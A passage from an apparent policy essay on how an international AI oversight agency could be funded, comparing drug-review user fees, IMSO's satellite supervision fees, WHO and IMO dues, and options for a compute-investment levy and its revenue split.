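A drug company pays the fee when it applies for approval, whatever the agency decides, and the law sets the total that the fees should raise instead of a percentage of drug sales. The agency therefore loses little by rejecting a drug, which makes this arrangement much safer than a fixed-rate levy on computing.

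But the companies do bargain over what the fees should achieve. The fee programme lapses unless Congress renews it every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates a set of performance goals with the industry. The main goals commit the agency to act on 90% of standard applications within about ten months and 90% of priority applications within about six.

The fees paid for more reviewers, and approval times fell by about half over the programme's first decade, which benefited patients as well as companies. But the companies' money also shaped which parts of the agency grew. Until 2002, the law didn't let the agency spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, work that the companies had less reason to want.

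Researchers and agency staff disagree about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They first reported that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Agency staff replied that the data contained errors and that they found no statistically reliable link after correcting them. Carpenter and his colleagues made their own corrections and still found one.

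Reviewers may also spend longer on drugs that worry them, so the drugs approved near a deadline could have been riskier from the start. That can't be the whole explanation, since the comparison group included drugs that ran past their deadlines. The study is evidence about deadlines more than about fees, because Congress could have imposed the same deadlines and paid the reviewers from general taxation. The fees matter because they gave the companies a regular opportunity to ask for faster reviews.

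AI companies would surely ask for deadlines too, because a developer with thousands of idle chips loses money every day it waits for permission to start a training run. Some deadlines would be reasonable, since an agency with none could delay a company indefinitely. But the governing body should set them separately from the levy, and an inspector who needs more time should be able to take it without putting the agency's income next year at risk.

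### The satellite companies that pay their overseer

The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), a small body in London, is a closer match for an international agency. It checks that satellite companies keep carrying ships' distress calls, and those companies pay for the checking. For most of IMSO's history, the largest company it oversaw was Inmarsat, which began as an intergovernmental organisation. States later moved Inmarsat's satellites and business into a private company and kept IMSO to protect the public service, according to the preamble to IMSO's *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization* (2024).

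IMSO had 112 member states at the end of 2025 and oversaw two companies, Inmarsat and Iridium. IMSO (2025) tells governments considering membership that joining costs them nothing. The Convention requires the satellite companies to pay for the staff, the meetings of member states and the oversight. States pay only to send their own delegates. IMSO also audits a system for tracking ships, and the centres that run that system pay for the audits, mostly with government money.

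States, rather than the companies, set the charges through IMSO's Assembly, where each state has one vote. The Assembly approves the budget and adopts the formula for dividing it among the companies. Under IMSO's *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026), the model for its contracts with the companies, each company pays a fixed annual supervisory fee, so IMSO's income doesn't rise or fall with satellite traffic.

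The fees IMSO charges satellite companies closely follow its costs. According to its *General Information and Financial Statements* (2026), the companies contributed £1.22 million for 2025. Overseeing them cost about £943,000, and after adding other income and putting £15,000 into a reserve, IMSO credited £361,000 back to them. The cost had fallen by 18% since 2024. Nearly all of the fall came from office costs, and spending on staff rose slightly, so the fall is weak evidence of pressure from the companies.

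The companies still have some influence over the budget. IMSO is supposed to consult each of them informally while preparing the budget and to report their concerns to the member states. Its accounts describe its budgets as "agreed with the funding parties". The companies may also attend the Assembly as observers and speak about their agreements.

Companies have more room to bargain over unexpected costs. If an oversight problem forces IMSO to spend more than it planned, it can ask the company for the money, but the two sides then negotiate how much the company should reasonably pay, "if any". The Assembly hears the outcome and decides what to do. An AI agency would instead need a reserve that no payer could block, because its largest unplanned costs would come from investigating accidents, and under IMSO's arrangement the company under investigation would be negotiating over the bill.

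The agreement deals much better with threats to leave. A company must give five years' notice before it stops providing the service altogether. IMSO must confirm the departure, and the IMO, the UN's shipping regulator, must endorse it. A company that loses its recognition for breaking the rules keeps paying its share until the end of the two-year budget period.

After that, IMSO depends on the remaining companies. With two companies sharing the budget equally, losing one would double the other's bill. IMSO could therefore have a financial reason to overlook a serious failure, but the IMO, which doesn't depend on satellite companies for its income, decides whether to suspend or withdraw a company's recognition. Before that, IMSO sends the company a warning letter, then a letter of non-compliance, and finally makes a recommendation to the IMO. IMSO still decides whether to start a case, and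 its warning letters are confidential, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had been lenient with a company.

IMSO has also prepared for disputes with the companies that pay it. At the end of 2024 it held £100,000 that it could use only to enforce its agreement with Inmarsat. Inmarsat signed a new agreement in September 2025, according to IMSO's *Viasat+Inmarsat reaffirms commitment to GMDSS* (2025), and by the end of that year the balance was gone. The model agreement makes the company pay for any arbitration, including IMSO's reasonable legal fees. An AI agency would need something similar, since the largest developers could afford far more lawyers than it could.

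IMSO's experience suggests that company funding can work in practice, but it is weaker evidence about the pressure an AI agency would face. IMSO's total income in 2025 was about £1.4 million, perhaps one two-hundredth of what a $400 million agency would need, and few companies would risk a dispute over so small a bill. The law also requires most large ships on international voyages to carry approved distress equipment, so IMO recognition helps a satellite company win customers. A company that sells emergency communications already wants them to work reliably, as IMSO asks, but an AI agency might have to tell the companies that fund it not to build their most valuable product.

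### Would states be better paymasters?

An agency funded by states also has to keep its funders satisfied. Curl points to the World Health Organization, which in 2024 got more than 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions that donors could withdraw at any time. Critics accuse it of paying more attention to donors than to global health. Some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus an international emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions.

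The WHO's need for China's cooperation probably explains that case better than money does. China's voluntary contributions made up only a small part of the WHO's income, but the WHO needed Chinese officials to share information and let its experts into the country. An AI agency would depend on host governments in the same way. If American or Chinese officials could keep its inspectors out of data centres, it would have reason to avoid offending them even if its income were secure.

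Donors influence the WHO more routinely by choosing what their money pays for. Curl explains that gifts for a named use let donors bypass the governing body, for example by barring an organisation from spending the money in countries the donor has sanctioned. Staff must also spend time raising the money and reporting on it. A disease that no donor cares about may get little attention, whatever the member states have voted for.

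The WHO's members have tried to reduce this dependence. In 2022 they agreed to raise their dues, known as assessed contributions, in stages to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20% rise in 2023 and another in May 2025, for the 2026–27 budget. Together these raise dues by 44%, but meeting the target requires dues to more than double. The members also had to cut the 2026–27 budget to about $4.2 billion after the United States announced that it was leaving, so the higher dues partly made up for lost money instead of replacing donors' gifts.

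Raising the assessed share takes away a donor's power to pick projects, but the largest members can still withhold their dues or leave. Company funding would reduce the members' power over the agency but give some to the companies. It is unclear how much better off the agency would be, because the same few countries host most of the computing power that would be charged under either a levy or a compute-based assessment. An American developer that disliked an inspection could complain to its own government, which would vote on the agency's budget and decide whether American courts enforced the levy. With company funding, the agency would therefore depend on the companies as well as on governments.

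One advantage of funding the agency through states' dues is that most states don't build frontier models and would gain from strict inspections, so most of its funders would want it to do its job. With an AI levy, almost every funder would be a company that the agency inspects. This is a good reason to let states decide the agency's budget even if companies supply all the money.

### Letting companies pay without letting them choose

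Companies have the most power over an overseer when they can replace it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the safety of the securities they sold. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had reason to rate generously, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. Drug companies also pay for the reviews of their products, but they can't choose a more lenient regulator if they want to sell in the American market.

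AI evaluation currently looks more like credit rating. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers mostly decide which outside evaluators to admit, what to show them and how much time to give them. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies, and there are already disputes over what those evaluators may publish. A California law passed the same month lets the state approve "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that check AI systems against set criteria, but doesn't require any company to use one.

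Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to make companies pay for such checks in advance, into a common fund. The money would then reach the evaluators as follows:

1. A publicly accountable body approves the fund's budget and the fees. The fees depend on the expected work, such as how complex an evaluation is and how much a model has changed.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither the companies nor the evaluators have any role in governing it.
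3. Qualified evaluators submit plans for the work, and a committee picks one on its expertise and on possible conflicts of interest as well as price. A company may object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict or lacks the right skills, but it can't name a replacement.
4. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of work. It doesn't need to see the findings, so it can't easily punish an evaluator for reaching the wrong ones.

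They would also set aside part of the fund for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that spending. This addresses a weakness in IMSO's contracts, under which unplanned work leads to a negotiation with the payer.

The proposal is untested, and several of its authors belong to organisations that promote independent evaluation and might benefit from compulsory funding. It concerns national evaluators, mainly American ones, whose fees a legislature could enforce. Most of its other features could also be used for an international agency, with the states in the governing body approving the budget.

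Companies could also dispute fees based on workload. A developer could describe a new model as a minor update to move into a cheaper category, and an agency that relied on that description might inspect the model too lightly. The agency would have to decide the category itself and charge for any extra work later. IMSO once solved a similar problem by charging a daily rate for work outside its oversight of Inmarsat, such as examining a new system. The rate was its annual oversight budget divided by 260 working days, which came to £2,500 in 2011, according to a record held by the IHO, the international body for sea charts. A rate set this way leaves little to negotiate, and the existing payer doesn't have to fund the examination of a rival.

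Some existing overseers get much of their money from companies they do not supervise. America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, for example, supervises auditors but charges fees to the companies whose accounts they check. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the board's budget and fees. An AI levy could similarly fall on the owners of data centres instead of model developers. This would help less than it does in accounting, because several of the largest developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do.

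Companies could also prepay several years of an agency's funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of work by its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta couldn't take that money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board needs Meta to keep adding to the trust. Prepayment protects an agency only until it needs more money, so a treaty would have to fix the later payments as well.

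An agency with an independent levy could still come to depend on the companies it inspects if it accepted free computing power or engineers on loan from them. Curl recommends that an AI organisation be able to do its essential work without voluntary contributions, and repeats rules for accepting them that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed. Each project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could provide more than a set share of a programme's budget, and the organisation would decide in advance what conditions donors may attach. For gifts of computing power, the cap on each donor's share would matter most, because an agency that ran all its tests on one company's machines would find it hard to shut down that company's training runs.

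## How much of a levy would oversight need, and where could the rest go?

An agency that enforced AI standards would cost very little compared with what the industry spends. In his 2024 review, Curl grouped 20 international organisations by function and used their budgets to estimate what an AI body with each function would cost. His ranges are wide because the organisations differ so much. For example, the UN's climate science panel costs about $10 million a year and the International Space Station about $3 billion.

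The last column of the table compares his estimates with $730 billion, the midpoint of the range that, as of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to invest in 2026.

| Function | Estimated cost per year | Levy on $730 billion that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | 0.0007–0.007% |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | 0.007–0.07% |
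| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | 0.007–0.07% |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–$1 billion | 0.014–0.14% |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | 0.14–1.4% |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1–10 billion | 0.14–1.4% |

Inspections are part of enforcing standards. The dues that fund the nuclear inspectors, roughly €400 million a year, are near the top of that range. Curl's suggested audit fees of about $10 million would cover at most a fifth of the cost.

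Curl's figures are now two years old, and they show what comparable bodies spend, not what particular AI inspections would cost. The industry has also grown a lot since then. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that the four companies invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is 84% of what they invested in all of 2024. That puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion, so their annual investment has nearly tripled. If the cost of oversight had grown as fast, the top of Curl's range would now be about $1.5 billion.

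It probably hasn't, because a training run that uses ten times as much computing power doesn't need ten times as many inspectors. But the agency might need to do more than enforce standards. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, states would expect it to investigate and help contain the damage, which Curl counts as crisis response. His ranges for the two kinds of work add up to $150 million to $1.5 billion, or somewhat less if they shared staff. Salaries could also raise costs, since governments already struggle to compete with companies for AI experts, as Faivre and Cen point out. A budget of $500 million still seems a reasonable starting point, but a treaty should allow it to double.

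Curl thinks an enforcement agency is less likely to fail for lack of money than because the few countries that control the supply of AI chips have little reason to share that control.

### What would a levy raise?

A 0.1% levy on $730 billion would raise $730 million, and a 1% levy would raise $7.3 billion. A levy of just under 0.07% would fund an agency that needs $500 million.

These sums are approximate because capital spending is only a proxy for taxable computing. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish investment site, points out that capital spending also pays for buildings, electricity connections, cooling and networks. Amazon's total includes warehouses too. But the four-company figure leaves out every Chinese company and SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты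 потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, though some of that was presumably for rockets.

Capital spending also measures what companies buy in a year, not what they own or use. A company that stopped buying chips would owe nothing on this base, even while it trained models on last year's chips. Companies' spending can also be counted differently. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' total for the first nine months of 2026 at over $515 billion, while the Turkish article puts it at $497 billion, perhaps because they treat leased equipment differently. At a rate of 0.07%, that gap would change the levy by about $13 million, enough for a company to dispute.

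The levy's base could grow quickly. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could invest $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That estimate may cover more than four companies, but if the whole increase were real growth, a 0.07% levy would raise $814 million instead of $511 million, without anyone deciding that oversight needed more money.

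It could also shrink. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results, and Google, Meta and Amazon had all spent more cash than they brought in, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors who want that cash back may force the companies to build less.

### One rate can't do every job

A levy sized for oversight would barely change prices. At 0.07%, a company building a $10 billion data centre would owe $7 million. In October, Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because of late deliveries of outside capacity, ten times what the whole levy would raise. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in US federal tax breaks in 2025, and trimming those breaks by less than 1% would pay for the agency.

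A levy meant to slow the industry would have to be far higher. Suppose the rate were 10% and companies responded by cutting their investment by a fifth. The levy would still raise about $58 billion a year, more than 100 times what a $500 million agency needs.

Replacing lost taxes on wages would also take a lot of money. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. Federal revenue is roughly $5 trillion a year, so a 1% fall in revenue from labour taxes would be about $37.5 billion. A levy of about 5% on the four companies' investment would make up that loss, raising 75 times the agency's budget.

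Reserving all of that for oversight would waste far more money than the oversized earmark in the earlier example. Governments that want an AI levy for other purposes therefore have to divide the revenue or charge a separate small levy for the agency.

### Four ways to set the agency's income

Suppose taxable spending is $750 billion a year, one country hosts 75% of it, and the agency needs $500 million. The 75% assumption comes from the American share of computing performance in the partial dataset described earlier. In cases where members have national levies, they all charge 0.2%, which raises $1.5 billion in total.

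Under a fixed share, the treaty gives the agency a third of whatever the levies raise. If they raise $1.5 billion, the agency gets $500 million and treasuries keep $1 billion. Everyone can predict the split but not the amounts.

A capped earmark gives the agency the first $500 million and the rest to the general budget. In an ordinary year, the agency gets the same amount as it would from a fixed share. The amounts differ when revenue changes, because under the capped earmark the agency has first claim on the money.

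The third method leaves no excess to divide, because members approve a budget and then set the rate that will raise it. Raising $500 million from a base of $750 billion would take a rate of 0.067%. A treasury that wanted more from AI would need its own separate tax. The international fund that compensates victims of oil spills from tankers already works this way. Its assembly decides how much the fund needs, and companies that receive oil pay in proportion to the amount they received in the previous calendar year. Contributions for 2025, based on oil received in 2024, were due by 1 March 2026, according to IOPC Funds (2025).

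The oil-spill fund also charges companies separately for expensive accidents. Its general fund pays up to 4 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account) for each spill. Above that, the assembly can set up a separate fund for the accident and charge companies according to the oil they received in the year before the spill. For a spill involving the tanker Bow Jubail, the assembly voted to collect £6.5 million, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025). An AI agency could similarly charge for a major investigation according to each company's computing in the year before the incident, so that a company couldn't reduce its bill by pausing its training afterwards.

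Setting a new rate every year is harder if national governments collect the levy. In the United States, a tax bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, as Faivre and Cen note, but Congress would still have to pass one each year or let an international body choose the rate of an American tax, and neither seems likely. Annual rate-setting is better suited to a direct levy, or to a national fee whose rate officials can adjust by a formula already in the law.

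A compute-based assessment also starts with a voted budget, but the bill goes to states instead of companies, so the country with 75% of the base owes $375 million. The main precedent is in shipping.

### How flag states pay for the IMO

The International Maritime Organization charges its members mostly by the size of their merchant fleets. IMO's *Resolution A.726(17)* (1991) divides its assessed budget into three parts:

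1. Members share 2.94% of the budget equally.
2. They divide about 12% according to what they pay the UN. A state that pays more than 10% of UN dues has 625 units, while one that pays 0.03% has a single unit.
3. They divide the rest, about 85%, by tonnage. Each state's first 50,000 tons are free, and every further 1,000 tons counts as one share.

Suppose a state has 10,050,000 tons of shipping, which gives it 10,000 of the million shares held by all members. It owes 1% of the part of the budget divided by tonnage. With a total budget of £37.5 million, that is about £319,000, plus its portions of the other two parts. An older version of the formula, shown in the *Explanatory Notes to Annex I* of IMCO (the organisation's former name), already combined UN dues with tonnage in 1980.

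Some small economies pay more of the IMO's budget than much larger ones. In 2008 Panama paid 19.2%, Liberia 8.6% and the Bahamas 5%, while the United States paid 3.2%, according to InterManager. Liberia's share had grown to just under 15% by 2025, when it owed £5.5 million of the £37.5 million budget, as Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues* reports. At the start of that year Liberia had 17.4% of the world's shipping capacity, according to the UN trade figures in Marina Civil's *The top registries and ship owning nations of the world*.

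Liberia and Panama have such large fleets because they let foreign owners register ships there. Hemmings, who works for an environmental group, argues in *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?* that tying the organisation's money and governance to tonnage weakens its response to climate change. He objects that the six largest flag states have more than half of the world's tonnage but 0.5% of its economic output. Computing power would be harder to move by changing its registration, because a data centre stays where it is when its owner registers in another country. Companies could still build their next data centre in a country that pays less, or in one outside the treaty.

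The IMO received nearly all of its members' contributions in 2024 (98%), and had 71% of the next year's by the end of May 2025, according to Ships & Ports' *IMO to Spend £86.88m in 2026 and 2027*. States more than a year late can't vote or stand in elections to its governing council, a stricter limit than the UN's two years. Before the election in late 2025, 49 states were behind, but some owed very little. Yemen owed £9.45, Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* reported. Russia owed £370,000 and said that sanctions had blocked its payments. A state in difficulty can ask to keep its vote if it submits a repayment schedule.

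An AI agency shouldn't expect to collect its dues as reliably as the IMO. Flag states earn money from registering ships and need influence over shipping rules, and even Liberia's bill was only about $7 million. The largest host of AI computing would owe more than 50 times that. A compute-based assessment would depend most on the United States, which pays a small part of the IMO's budget but has often been late in paying other international bodies.

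Counting AI chips would also be difficult. The IMO takes its tonnage figures from Lloyd's Register, a published list that states don't compile themselves, but nobody publishes a comparable register of AI chips. Until someone does, states would report the figures that determine their own bills, unless the agency's inspectors counted the chips. A free allowance, like the IMO's for the first 50,000 tons, would at least spare countries with one or two small data centres from detailed reporting.

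### Three shocks

The table shows how much the agency would receive in the year of each shock if it had no reserve. It assumes that the base shrinks evenly in every country, that members know about the smaller base or higher costs before they vote on the budget, and that the refusal comes after the bills go out. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Base halves (agency needs 500) | Largest host refuses to pay (agency needs 500) | Costs double (agency needs 1,000) |
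|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of one third | 250 | 125 | 500 |
| Capped earmark, excess pooled | 500 | 375, or 125 if each state has its own cap | 500 |
| Rate reset to meet a voted budget | 500 | 125 | 1,000 if members vote for it |
| Compute-based assessment | 500 | 125 | 1,000 if members vote for it |

If the base halves to $375 billion, the national levies raise $750 million, and an earmark of one third gives the agency $250 million. Under a capped earmark, the agency still receives its $500 million first, leaving $250 million for treasuries. If the rate is instead reset to raise $500 million, it doubles to 0.133%. Under the assessment, each state pays the same amount as before because its share of the base is unchanged.

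The capped earmark works well here only because the levy raises three times what the agency needs. If states charged 0.067%, just enough to fund the agency, and the base then halved, the agency would get $250 million, the same as it would from a fixed share of the whole levy. A capped earmark therefore protects the agency when the levy also raises money for some larger purpose.

Refusal by one country does much more damage. The other members' levies raise $375 million on $187.5 billion of taxable spending. The agency gets $125 million from these members under a fixed share, a 0.067% rate paid by their companies, or an assessment on the states. The capped earmark brings in $375 million only if those states must hand over all their levy revenue until the agency reaches its cap. They would then give up three times the usual amount while the country that refused kept $1.125 billion. Few would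 sign a treaty that allowed this, so each state would probably insist on its own cap, which would limit the agency to $125 million under this rule too.

A refusal this complete has a precedent at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose figures show that by the end of 2025 the United States had paid none of that year's dues. The United States sent $44 million and €29 million during the year, but the money evidently went towards older debts. The FAO depends on the United States for 22% of its dues, rather than 75%.

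The 22% cap considered earlier would limit the loss to $110 million, but the other countries, which have a quarter of the computing, would then owe $390 million. They would pay more than ten times as much per dollar of taxable spending as the largest host.

If the host never returned, the agency would need $500 million from the remaining members every year. Resetting the rate to raise that much would quadruple the levy on their companies to 0.267%. That is still a small tax, but only companies in countries that had stayed in the treaty would pay it, and some of those countries might leave too.

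If costs double, a fixed share covers half of what the agency needs, and members would have to amend the treaty to change the share. The capped earmark leaves the same gap, even though treasuries hold another $1 billion of levy revenue. With a voted budget, members can provide the full $1 billion if they agree to. Under the assessment, the largest host's bill would rise from $375 million to $750 million, and that host would surely argue that the agency could manage with less.

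Letting members vote on the cap each year would fix most of the capped earmark's weakness. They could raise it from $500 million to $1 billion without changing the tax, and treasuries would still keep $500 million. If the levy's rate instead rose with the agency's budget, companies would pay for each extra inspector and would lobby against the hiring. Under a constant rate, they owe the same whatever the agency spends, and any increase in its budget comes out of the money finance ministries receive. Ministries may be tough opponents, but their opposition is less of a problem because the agency doesn't inspect them. The old cap should stay in place until members agree on a new one, so that ministries can't use a deadlock to cut off the agency's funding.

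### Who gets the rest?

Whoever receives the excess from a capped earmark bears most of the revenue risk. In the example, treasuries keep $1 billion in an ordinary year and $250 million when the base halves, so a 50% fall in levy revenue cuts the excess by 75%. If the base doubles, the excess rises to $2.5 billion.

This matters for workers, the most popular choice to receive the money. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll in which 69% of working-class American voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and spending the money on support for workers. If AI takes jobs while the industry booms, the excess will grow along with the need for support. But if an AI crash causes a recession, workers will lose jobs just as most of the excess disappears. A government that promised such support would have to back it with general revenue, so reserving the excess for workers would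 make little practical difference.

Irregular revenue is easier to use for one-off investments than for recurring spending. Faivre and Cen suggest spending some AI tax revenue on electricity grids and on lower bills for people living near data centres. A government could speed up or postpone grid upgrades as revenue changed, but it would have to avoid leaving projects half built.

National pooling does little for countries without an AI industry. The state with 75% of the base would keep $750 million of the $1 billion excess, while a state with 0.1% would keep $1 million. Even the whole excess would barely reach the low end of Curl's range for an organisation that shares AI's benefits. A larger levy could pay for such an organisation, but it would probably meet the same objections as the shipping fund. States that want both oversight and benefit sharing could put them in separate agreements,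 so that a country could accept inspections without agreeing to send aid.
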